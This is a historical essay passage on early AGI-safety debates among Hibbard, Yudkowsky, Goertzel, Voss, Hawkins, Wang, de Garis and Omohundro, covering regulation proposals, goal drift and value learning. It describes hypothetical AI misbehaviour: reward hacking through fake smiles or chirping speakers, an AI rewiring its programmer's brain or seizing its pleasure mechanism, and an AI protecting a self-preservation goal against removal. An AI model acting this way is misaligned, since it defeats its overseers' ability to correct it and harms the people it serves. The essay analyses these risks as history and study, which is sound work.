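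Goertzel thought the two men were really disagreeing about the speed of takeoff. He wrote on 23 May that regulation and careful peer review could help in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard answered that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the explosive stage, partly because a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement. He considered regulation "counter-productive" while nothing close to real intelligence existed. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of Goertzel's point, saying he might write the matter off "as ordinary politics" if AIs were going to arrive gradually and officials could understand the design choices that mattered.

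Hibbard's second objection was that the recommendations depended on undefined words, such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", which a company could define to suit itself. Yudkowsky accepted that the terms were undefined. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses and computations it knew how to perform, and he agreed that it was alarming not to have one. But he said the Guidelines were never meant to force programmers to act against their will. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough "to have written the same guidelines from scratch". This is a damaging admission about a standard, because a researcher who understood that much wouldn't need it.

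Hibbard next criticised the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*. He pointed out that the AI would have to know most people very well before it could separate what humans share from what is personal, and by then it would already be superintelligent. The book left it to the programmers to choose the values that would guide the AI until that point. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not be acting in the world and that, if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer told it, perhaps with a veto. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should be restricted, but noted that an AI could hardly work out what humanity has in common without access to large numbers of people.

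Hibbard's last objection was that the book's model of intelligence relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning. He regarded reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, as more basic. Its hardest task is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions earned a much later reward. On this view, reasoning developed to solve that problem. Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning followed from Bayesian reasoning and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed any such thing. His point was that any sufficiently intelligent mind would understand where it came from, yet recommendation 5 treated this as a safety feature. He argued that safety should come from the AI's values.

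Schoon defended the institute's approach, arguing that an AI which understood the reasons for its values could rebuild them if something corrupted them. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values", so somebody still had to specify the first ones precisely. Yudkowsky had admitted much the same in *Creating Friendly AI*.

### Hibbard's alternative and his draft law

Hibbard proposed starting an AI with simple measures of human happiness. He wrote that a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and connects these simple values to a much richer understanding of her as its mind develops. He expected an AI likewise to progress from recognising happy people to understanding what makes people happy in the long term. Its values would also change as human values changed, which he thought would keep people "in the loop". The AI's teachers would have to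 be well-adjusted people who worked under public monitoring and had passed the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons.

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no previous advocate of regulation had met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard offered a draft. It covered any machine that could perform at least *N* operations a second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup>, about 25 times the speed of a Japanese supercomputer he used as an illustration. Most weather models would be exempt because they don't learn. Any machine covered by the rule must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would use examples to train an algorithm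 to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language.

He described two ways to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit, apart from harmless applications with an exemption. Ordinary buyers could get chips of up to about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, so it would take a thousand of them to reach the limit. Chips would also contain a device that detected large clusters and shut them down if they had no inspection certificate. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced them that the design complied. Treaties and an international inspection agency would cover other countries.

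Hibbard admitted his inexperience in politics and law enforcement, and he listed ways the plan could fail. Goertzel's Novamente, for example, might reach human-level intelligence at 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, a ten-thousandth of the limit. Still, Hibbard had partly met the challenge, because inspectors can count chips and find large computer centres without understanding how a mind works. The clause about happiness was much weaker, because an AI could comply with it fully and still be lethal.

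Yudkowsky attacked that clause the same day. He argued that an AI could satisfy it with a drug that made people look happy, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work while it was unable to replace people or expected to lose a fight with them, so nobody would notice the fault in time. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would know that human happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also said that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any concrete definition of values, and that this was why the institute had left its own definition open to abuse.

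By then the exchange had become heated. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy gave people the "illusion of infallibility" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

### The smiling faces

Three years later, Yudkowsky used smiling faces in place of the mannequins in a draft chapter for a book that Nick Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's original 2001 proposal to hard-wire an AI to recognise human happiness and value it, and asked whether such an AI would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared the problem to a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to spot cloudy days.

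In his answer of 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a neural network like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a smiley face would not fool it. His newer design, from 2004, had two layers. One layer would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its judgements would count as correct when the humans it already recognised agreed with them. The other would learn to act in ways that made those humans happy.

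Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with sorting them as people would. Any AI can tell a smiling person from a tiny picture of a smile, but it may still put them in the same group. He imagined an AI that has learned from three smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones. Later it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. It might count only the human smiles as good, or the smiley faces as well, and both answers fit the examples it learned from. The original labels alone rule out none of the 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways to divide the eighteen things into good and bad. The AI also needs some tendency to generalise as its trainers would, and greater intelligence does not supply that by itself. He did not think the second layer helped either, because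 an AI that sought human agreement might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree about most classifications, and almost unanimously about what counts as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He found it inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

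Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, though he proved less than he claimed. The machine he described could distinguish the two. It might know that people would object and still pursue the goal that its training had actually produced. Hibbard's remedy works only if the AI already cares about real human agreement, and it would have to learn what such agreement is from examples too. But Yudkowsky's example shows only that the failure is possible. Real learning systems generalise in some ways far more readily than others, and neither man had evidence about how a very capable one would generalise.

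The disagreement continued in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI*, which discussed whether machines could learn human values. Hibbard held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn them. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, agreed but said that being able to learn human values did not give a machine a motive to act on them. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution and attributed their difference to intuition.

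### What became of the Guidelines

There is no sign that any AGI project adopted the Guidelines. The institute never built its own seed AI, which was the obvious candidate. By 2006 Yudkowsky wanted links to *Creating Friendly AI* redirected to his new chapter. In the June exchange he said that, offhand, he could not think of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard probability theory. He did stand by some of its criticisms of other methods. Hibbard had also given up hard-wired recognition of happiness, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

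Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Collective Volition, addressed an earlier complaint by dropping undefined words like "valid" and "good". Hibbard (2005) welcomed this change in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, but he thought the institute was still discounting politics. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later wrote *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, in which they argued that a guarantee of Friendliness was probably impossible and proposed nine ways to improve the odds.

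The institute's position on government also softened. In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser said he was not sure whether the technical or the political problem was harder. He suggested that governments might treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, which could slow its development, though he warned that this treatment might start an arms race instead.

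## Ben Goertzel's Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel had more use for a theory of Friendliness than most readers of the Guidelines, because he was trying to build an AGI himself. He started in 1997 at Webmind, which at one point had 130 staff. After Webmind collapsed in 2001, he carried on with a smaller group and a new design called Novamente. The Singularity Institute still had no programming team in 2003.

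### How Webmind raised its money

In late 1996 Goertzel was a research fellow in Perth, Australia. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, found his fiction online, and then his article about the "global brain", an intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. He thought nobody could build it directly, but that a program able to read the whole Internet, understand much of it and add to it might bring it about. The two of them started a company to write that program, as Goertzel (2001) described in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*.

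The company, at first called Intelligenesis, had six founders. It had almost no money until early 1998, when Pazer's family put in enough to last about three months. The founders hoped to keep the company going by using parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets from the news. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted wealthy readers, a friend made a large loan, and a small Chicago venture capital firm invested. More than once, the money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the staff had to be paid.

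Most of these investors could not judge whether the software would ever think, let alone whether it would be safe. By Goertzel's account, they saw clever people doing something exciting in the middle of the Internet bubble. A partner at the Chicago firm pitched Webmind as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because an investor would have a good story to tell even if the company turned out to be a swindle.

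In 1999 the company hired a new chief executive, Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS. He also invested a substantial sum of his own money. In Intelligenesis's announcement, Goertzel said Siciliano understood the need to concentrate on financial products for the time being while the core AI work continued. Rogers, a trade journalist, reported the company's claim that Webmind would turn networked data into a constantly changing "semantic network", a web of linked concepts.

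Market prediction was almost impossible to sell, because too many people already claimed to have a system that worked. The company turned to software that sorts documents into categories, and a few customers bought it, including the American office of a large Swiss bank. Goertzel claimed that this product was 98 per cent accurate and its rivals only 40 to 60 per cent, but he gave no details of the test.

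### The AI Engine and the collapse

Webmind's main project was the AI Engine. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) presented it as a design for "real AI" with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. The design followed a theory from Goertzel's academic years, in which a mind is a large population of small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. A prototype he wrote in 1994 had used up the computer's memory and done little else.

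The engine had separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and "psyche", which covered feelings, goals and motivations. Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, brought his own half-finished thinking machine, and the team built many of its ideas into the engine. Pennachin was a 21-year-old student in Brazil when he joined in 1998, offering to work free for a month. He built up a Brazilian office of 60 people, which rewrote the core of the engine in 1999 and 2000.

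By the start of 2001 the engineers had version 0.5, the first in which all the modules worked together. It contained more than 750,000 lines of Java code and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anybody to teach it. It needed teaching because the team had concluded that they were building a baby, which would have to learn from people in a simple simulated world of files and directories. For example, it would understand a sentence about moving house by comparing that with moving a file. The engine also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be, and slow experiments made it very hard to find good values. One engineer had just rewritten the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, which gave Goertzel new hope.

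Webmind ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001. An overseas media company that had promised to invest had withdrawn after eight months of negotiation, and a large part of a replacement deal had fallen through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. The Brazilian staff, who knew little about these problems, learned by email that it was their last day.

Webmind Inc. said in its bankruptcy announcement that the engine was scheduled for completion in mid-2002 and that the finished system was supposed to display "true human-level intelligence". Goertzel considered the engine three-quarters finished and compared his team to engineers who had built a rocket except for the nosecone. Nobody could check that estimate, since nobody had ever built a thinking machine, and speed and tuning problems can easily take up most of a project. Some of his colleagues were even more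 confident, including one who went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself and expected to need three months.

By the company's own forecast, human-level AI had been little more than a year away. Yet Goertzel's long essay on the collapse contains nothing about whether such a machine might be dangerous. Near the end he imagined finishing it in his spare time and unleashing it on the Internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the music-sharing service. An essay about a bankruptcy need not cover safety, and he had been discussing Friendly AI with Yudkowsky since the previous autumn. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that they had put off a fuller discussion until he had read Webmind's design documents and Goertzel had read the unpublished work on Friendly AI. But if Goertzel had really expected a human-level machine within a year or so, and had been as worried about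 it as Yudkowsky was, he probably would not have joked about releasing it.

### Novamente's design

A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the AI without pay. They also needed an income, and by June 2001 Goertzel was looking for investors in Cognitive Bioscience, a firm that would analyse data on genes and proteins. According to its *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), the firm consisted of about a dozen former Webmind staff and would use an "artificial cognition technology" called Biomind. The plan was much like Webmind's, but for biology instead of finance.

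The general design became Novamente, whose name is Portuguese for "again" and can also be split into the words for "new mind". Novamente stored knowledge as nodes and links. A node might stand for a concept, a feeling or a goal, and a link for a relation, such as a cat being a kind of animal. Most concepts were spread across many nodes, so an engineer could not find the whole concept of happiness in any one place in the network.

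Several processes worked on this network. Activation spread along the links, moving the system's attention from one idea to related ones. Probabilistic inference derived new links from existing ones and estimated how far to trust them. Evolutionary learning produced many candidate concepts or procedures, kept those that did best and varied them to make more. At Webmind, Goertzel had planned for such methods to help one another, with loose associations guiding the reasoning and the reasoning testing the concepts that evolution produced.

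Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, doubted that "generic" methods such as evolution and neural networks would add up to general intelligence. A programmer can apply them to anything, but he thought they usually solved only a tiny fraction of special cases. In another message, he wrote that Novamente followed traditional computer science in treating cognition as a separate process, and he cited brain research on mental imagery. His own theory gave the senses a larger part. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, proposed specialised processes on five levels: program code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

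If Yudkowsky was right, Novamente would probably never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Its goals would matter only if Goertzel's optimism was justified, so Goertzel had the stronger reason to get them right.

### A goal node for Friendliness

Goertzel praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in an endorsement printed at the front of the book. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how Novamente's goals would work. Goertzel (2002) answered in *Novamente goal system*, posted to the SL4 list on 8 March, with a short section on Friendly AI that he had just typed for a book about Novamente. He called it a first draft and "not at all polished".

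Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but Goertzel thought he could get much the same effect as Yudkowsky's design with a node called MaximizeFriendliness. The programmers would constantly feed activation to this node so that the system always paid attention to Friendliness. They would also encourage the system to form links from its other goals to this one, marking each as a special case of maximising Friendliness. A system with the goal of learning chemistry, for instance, would keep looking for a way to treat that goal as part of being Friendly.

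This is looser than Yudkowsky's arrangement, in which a subgoal has no value except what it contributes to Friendliness. Novamente would only tend to connect its goals this way, and a goal it had not yet connected could presumably still influence its behaviour. The scheme also relied on "appropriate parameter settings". Webmind's engineers had struggled to find settings that made their system work at all. A system that can rewrite itself can also change these settings.

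### Why the goal might drift

Goertzel had doubts about the scheme himself. He imagined an AI that rewrites itself in order to stay Friendly but makes a small error, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then uses this poorer judgement to plan its next rewrite, which may lead to a further error, and so on. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, but he could not tell whether the errors would add up until the AI's idea of Friendliness had little to do with the original.

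Goertzel gave no figures, but a simple calculation illustrates the worry. If each rewrite independently has a 0.999 probability of preserving the goal, the probability that the goal survives *n* rewrites is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.37 for a thousand rewrites. For the goal to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, the risk of losing it at each rewrite could be no more than about one in 100,000.

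The illustration simplifies his argument by treating the goal as either intact or lost, whereas he described a gradual decline. It also assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, although an AI whose judgement has already slipped is probably more likely to slip again.

Goertzel then considered giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be extremely difficult, because a concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. If the system connects Friendliness with not harming people, and later revises its ideas about what counts as harm or as a person, the Friendliness node may look exactly as it did before but lead to different actions. Goertzel thought even a superhuman Novamente probably could not keep the full meaning constant through large rewrites. It might invent a way to do so, but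 perhaps only after its concept had drifted from what the programmers meant.

This argument shows that an AI can't keep everything about a concept fixed, but it wouldn't need to. Somebody who learns that fish feel pain will change their mind about what counts as cruelty, and most people would call that an improvement. An AI would have to preserve whatever makes such a change an improvement rather than a corruption, and nobody could say exactly what that was. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had tried to address this by having the AI treat its idea of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself, so that it could correct the guess. But the AI's understanding of what it was guessing about would also depend on its other concepts, so that understanding could drift too.

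Goertzel suggested keeping the AI in constant contact with Friendly human beings. People who often talk to each other tend to use concepts in the same way, and he hoped that an AI living in a human community would keep a humanlike idea of Friendliness. He did not claim that this would certainly work. An AI much cleverer than its companions might change their ideas instead. The approach also requires a soft takeoff, because an AI that rewrote itself a thousand times in a week would have little time to talk with people between versions.

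### Yudkowsky's objection to the idea of drift

Goertzel continued the argument that spring by comparing an AI's goal system to the weather, another complex system whose behaviour nobody can predict from first principles. He wrote that people had liked making rough arguments about the stability of weather until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He expected intuitions about the stability of goals, including his own, to be just as unreliable.

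On 3 May 2002 Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, which is an intelligent being that makes choices. He said that anyone who sees a self-improving mind as "randomly drifting" will overlook the forces that make the process more than that. In terms of the illustration, he denied that the rewrites are like a thousand separate throws of the dice, because the AI would be trying to keep its goal and could look for mistakes and correct them.

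This could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each rewrite still has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the goal, but the AI checks its plans and catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes before going ahead. The risk per rewrite falls to one in 100,000, and the goal has about a 99% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. However, the AI has to check its plans against its own idea of Friendliness. If that idea is already slightly wrong, the check may miss the very errors that worried Goertzel. Yudkowsky had not shown that the AI could notice when its own standard had become wrong, as his approach required.

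He also did not think an AI would have this ability automatically. If someone looked at a finished Friendly AI and saw only "a complex nonlinear dynamic", he wrote, its designers had completely failed. They would have to understand intelligence well enough to build something that really was trying to improve itself morally. He complained that every analogy he might use to explain this was misleading. His account describes success but gives no way to tell whether a particular design has achieved it. Goertzel's comparison with the weather was inconclusive as well. Weather is chaotic from day to day, but summers are reliably warmer than winters, so a chaotic goal system might stay within safe limits.

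Goertzel returned to the problem in a 2020 blog post, *Approximate Goal Preservation*. Using a new mathematical approach, he tentatively concluded that the goals of an extremely powerful AGI might stay roughly the same in spirit as it rewrote itself. He found this "not entirely reassuring", but it was closer to Yudkowsky's position in 2002 than to his own.

### "Thoughts on AI Morality"

In May 2002 Goertzel proposed an alternative to Friendliness in an essay called *Thoughts on AI Morality* (Goertzel, 2002). He wanted to know which values were likely to survive in an AI that kept making itself more intelligent, and how its builders could give it values they approved of.

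Goertzel distinguished basic values from the derived values that people build on them. Nearly everyone values human life, but Americans and Europeans derive different views on capital punishment from this. He expected an AGI's moral rules to differ from ours even more, since it would not share our biology. An AGI might value life in general, for example, and treat the value of human life as a special case, much as people treat the value of cows.

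In Goertzel's "value hierarchy", the most abstract values are at the top and more concrete ones follow from them. But the lower values also support the higher ones, so the hierarchy is also a network of mutual influence. He called the combination a "value dual network". The part of a mind that handles an abstract concept also has a good deal of control over the parts that handle particular cases of it. Goertzel believed that minds and other complex systems naturally settle into this form.

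Yudkowsky's design put a fairly concrete value, being good to humans, above more abstract ones. Goertzel expected a self-modifying AI to overturn this ordering, so he recommended starting with the natural hierarchy, in which the abstract values came first. He called the chances of failure in Yudkowsky's approach "extremely high", though he admitted that nobody had the science to estimate them. Two months earlier he had explained how to put Friendliness at the top of Novamente's goals, but he now considered this unwise in any AGI.

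#### Easy and Hard values

Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AGI to have into Easy and Hard. The Easy values included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse range of them and preserving old ones that had proved useful. In March, *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) had informally defined a pattern in something as a simpler process that approximately produces it. For example, the instruction to write "01" five hundred times is a pattern in the thousand-digit string it produces. A program can look for such patterns without knowing anything about people, so the programmers could build the Easy values in directly. They wired Novamente's PleasureNode, which roughly corresponded to the pleasure signals in a human brain, to respond when the system satisfied these values.

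The Hard values concerned life and the happiness of others. A young AI would not know what a happy person was, so nobody could write code that rewarded it for making people happy. The programmers might wait until it had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode by hand. Goertzel was wary of this because the concept would be scattered across the network. The programmers might fail to locate it accurately or might distort it when they connected it, and later rewrites might undo their work.

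Goertzel preferred teaching by experience. Teachers would directly increase the AI's pleasure when it was in the company of living things or happy people, and after enough repetition it would come to value them. To learn this way, the AI would need to see and hear well enough to recognise emotions. Novamente could not do this, and he postponed the work for at least a couple of years because he thought other problems were harder.

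Yudkowsky had already described a weakness in this kind of training in *Creating Friendly AI*, where one of his imaginary AIs offers to rewire its programmer's brain to get more approval. An AI that wants its PleasureNode satisfied, and knows that its teachers can satisfy it, has a reason to take control of the mechanism they use. Once it can rewrite its own code, it may be able to satisfy the node without them.

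Goertzel's experience with early prototypes led him to add another basic value, that the system should keep itself healthy. A young AI had to know that using up all its memory was bad without first working out that this would eventually harm other beings. He disliked the resemblance to human selfishness and thought the programmers might be able to remove this value later. Yudkowsky's argument about an AI with three supergoals suggests that removing it could be difficult, because an AI that wants to protect itself may also want to protect that goal.

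More seriously, the values Goertzel thought most likely to last were the ones that protected people least. An AI that cares only about new and varied patterns can find plenty of them in mathematics or astronomy. Goertzel recognised this, and warned that a system might reach superhuman intelligence without learning to tell whether a person was happy. He thought compassion, meaning indirectly feeling what others feel, would be key to AGIs treating people well. But an AI would have to recognise other people's feelings before it could share them, so compassion depended on the part of the plan he was least sure of. He said only that the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival".

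#### Abstract goals and everyday concepts

Yudkowsky replied within days in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), arguing that Goertzel had confused how a mind categorizes things with how it pursues goals. "Furniture" is a more abstract category than "chair", but that does not make furniture a higher goal. Yudkowsky thought that people's goals mostly concern what psychologists call basic-level categories, the most abstract ones a person can still picture. "Chair" is a standard example, since most people can picture a chair but not furniture in general.

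He thought much of Friendliness was also about things at this level, which people find easy to think about. Even if Friendliness turned out to be highly abstract, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping it stable, as long as the AI tied its abstract ideas to concrete ones and kept getting feedback, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

Yudkowsky was right that a goal's rank does not depend on how abstract it is. Many parents put their own child's safety above every general principle they hold, and their minds show no sign of reorganising to correct this. But Goertzel's prediction was about minds that, unlike the parents', rewrite themselves. The yes/no button would help only while the AI still cared what the programmer meant by pressing it.

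### Experiments before theory

Goertzel repeatedly stressed that his ideas were speculative. He had developed many of them on SL4 and in conversations with Yudkowsky and Peter Voss, and he expected to learn much more from experiments on AGIs below human level. In the exchange with Yudkowsky that May, he suggested that the real study of goal stability would not begin "until we have AI's of, say, chimp intelligence to experiment with". This was a reasonable scientific attitude, since neither man had any evidence for his theory, and experiments on an actual system could have shown which theory was closer to the truth.

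The plan's safety depended on how quickly a chimp-level AI would advance beyond that level. Goertzel accepted in his essay that a hard takeoff was plausible, and reported estimates of its length ranging from minutes to years. If it took only hours, the researchers would have to prevent the AI from rewriting itself until they had finished studying it. They would also have to know that it was still at the chimp level, and be willing to stop if the results were bad. In his March post, Goertzel had not set a test that Novamente had to pass before it could modify itself, or named a result that would make him give up the design.

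## Other AGI builders: Voss, Hawkins, Wang, de Garis and Omohundro

Goertzel spent years arguing about what aims his machine would have. Several other people were trying to build a general intelligence in the same decade, and most of them reached a view more quickly. Peter Voss and Jeff Hawkins did not expect a machine to have dangerous aims unless someone gave it such aims, while Pei Wang thought its aims would depend largely on its upbringing. Hugo de Garis expected a catastrophe but kept building. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any aim, even winning at chess, would give a capable machine reasons to do harm. If he was right, a machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it the kind of aims that Voss and Hawkins had in mind.

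### Peter Voss and the benign machine

Voss, an engineer who had built a business-software company, started Adaptive AI in 2001. According to Singularity 1 on 1, an interview series, he wanted to develop systems with a high degree of general intelligence and sell services based on them. In his chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, he described general intelligence as a small number of closely connected basic functions. A system with all of them would pick up knowledge and skills by itself and learn to improve its own thinking. He believed ordinary computers were already fast enough.

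Voss (2006) found an AGI that was purely a tool much more frightening than one with a mind of its own, because the tool would be only as moral as its user, whereas an independent mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". He saw little evidence that an AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to. He even expected AGI to make people more moral, though he knew this was controversial.

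Voss associated intelligence with good character, but he did not claim that one guarantees the other. He said it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first AGI, since a machine designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people with everyday tasks. This is sensible, but it weakens his case for the independent mind. If the builder's purpose shapes the machine's character, an AGI with a mind of its own can also have bad aims, and its owner may be unable to correct them.

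Voss also thought an AGI was very unlikely to desire life or liberty, because evolution gave people those desires. *About Peter Voss* lists an essay on the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI guidelines among his writings, so he had at least considered its proposals. But he thought the best precaution was for well-meaning people to build the first AGI, and his own business plan was to build it. In 2008 he founded Smart Action, a company that used his AGI engine to automate phone calls. In 2025 he was running a later company, Aigo, and arguing that large language models would not lead to AGI.

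### Jeff Hawkins and the brain without drives

Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, wanted to find out how the brain works and build machines on the same principle. Intel, MIT and a Berkeley faculty committee all turned him down, according to the *On Intelligence chapter summary* (2026), and he eventually became rich enough to pay for the research himself. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* dates his neuroscience institute to 2002 and his book *On Intelligence* to 2004. In March 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn the book's theory into software.

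Hawkins thought the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, stored sequences of patterns and used them to predict what would come next. Someone opening their own front door, for example, expects the handle to be in a certain place and notices at once if it has moved. He believed every part of the neocortex followed the same procedure, so an engineer who discovered it could use it for vision, speech or any other stream of data.

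In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins argued that people who fear intelligent machines confuse intelligence with human nature. He thought human beings resent slavery and fight for power because of emotional drives in the older parts of the brain. Numenta meant to copy only the neocortex. A machine without the older parts would not feel fear, greed or ambition, so Hawkins saw no reason for it to try to take over the world.

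He changed his mind very little. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports that he told a conference that AI was not inherently dangerous, although the ability to self-replicate was. He also expected to finish reverse-engineering the neocortex within five years. In a later conversation with the writer Sam Harris, described in *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he granted that there was some risk but denied that it was existential, because the machines would have only the brain that people gave them. By 2025 the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source effort that grew out of Numenta, was continuing the work.

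### Pei Wang and the machine's education

Wang had brought his own AI system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), to Webmind, and after the company closed he continued working on it as an academic at Temple University in Philadelphia. He had far less money there than Hawkins had, but he did not have to sell anything.

Wang took intelligence to be the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too little time, so NARS never treats a belief as certain. It attaches two numbers to each one. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a belief, and *w*<sup>+</sup> is the part of it that counts in the belief's favour, then

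frequency = *w*<sup>+</sup> / *w*

confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. A system that has seen one raven, a black one, believes that ravens are black with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten ravens, nine of them black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, however many ravens the system sees, so new evidence can always change its mind.

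NARS's goals are almost as changeable as its beliefs. People give it its first goals, and it derives others from what it has learned. Because its memory is limited, it may keep a derived goal after losing track of the original. If asked to keep a greenhouse warm, it may learn that this takes fuel, and then keep collecting fuel after people stop using the greenhouse. People do something similar when they start saving for a house and later hoard money for its own sake.

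Careful designers therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour just by choosing good initial goals. Wang thought people would have to make such a system moral largely by controlling its experience and teaching it, as they do with children. Like Goertzel's plan for Novamente, this needs a soft takeoff. Children also start life with some capacity for sympathy, and nobody knew how to give NARS an equivalent. Wang did not claim that his design solved the problem. He and his collaborators were still developing NARS as open-source software in 2025.

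### Hugo de Garis and the artilect war

De Garis was the most pessimistic of the five. In the 1990s, at the ATR research laboratories in Kyoto, he worked on an "artificial brain" made of many small neural networks. He evolved these networks on special hardware by generating candidates, testing them and breeding from the best, instead of designing each one. He hoped to combine tens of thousands of them to control a robot kitten, but never succeeded. De Garis later moved to a private laboratory in Brussels, then to Utah State University and finally to universities in China, so his funding came from a series of institutions.

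His book *The Artilect War* (2005) is about machines with godlike intelligence, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He expected humanity to split over whether to build them. The Cosmists would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, while the Terrans would accept no risk that the artilects might exterminate people, perhaps as casually as people kill insects. As the machines became more capable, the Terrans would have to attack before it was too late, and the Cosmists would expect this and prepare. De Garis thought the resulting war, probably late in the 21st century, could kill billions.

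Unlike Voss and Hawkins, de Garis thought much of the killing might happen before anyone finished a dangerous machine. He sympathised mainly with the Cosmists, though he admitted to being torn. He thought creating something so far above humanity was magnificent enough to justify the risk. He saw his book as a way to start the political debate early.

Few researchers have accepted as openly as de Garis that their own field might kill billions, but this made almost no difference to what he did. He could fairly say that a robot kitten threatened no one. But he named no point at which he would end his work, and his argument gave the Terrans a reason to stop him. He retired in 2010, and by 2025 he had no active AGI project.

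### Steve Omohundro's self-improving software

Omohundro became interested in self-improving AI partly because people are so bad at writing software. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he described an Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff because its program tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one. A programming error at a hospital in Panama gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation, and eight of them died. When he was helping to develop a programming language, fifteen researchers and graduate students studied a piece of code about 30 lines long and took six months to find a timing error in it. He concluded that people should not write software at all.

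Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, in Palo Alto, California, wanted to build a program that would take a precise description of a problem, the probability of each case it might face and the details of the hardware, and produce provably correct code that ran as fast as possible on average. The program would also have formal models of its own code, its logic and the machine it was running on, so that it could monitor its own operation and change any part of itself. The Kurzweil Library's *Steve Omohundro* (2007) gives his example of Microsoft Windows, which cannot diagnose its own crashes and needs a human engineer to fix them. A self-aware system would find the fault and repair its own code. Omohundro told a Stanford audience that nobody had built such a system yet, but that he knew of at least five groups trying.

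An engineer would naturally tell a system like this to maximise its performance. Omohundro warned that this would be "extremely dangerous", because a system with no other goal would have no preference for avoiding harm to others. Unlike Voss and Hawkins, he described a danger in the kind of product his own company was developing. He also advised the Singularity Institute and spoke at its September 2007 summit in San Francisco, which about 1,000 people attended.

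### *The Basic AI Drives*

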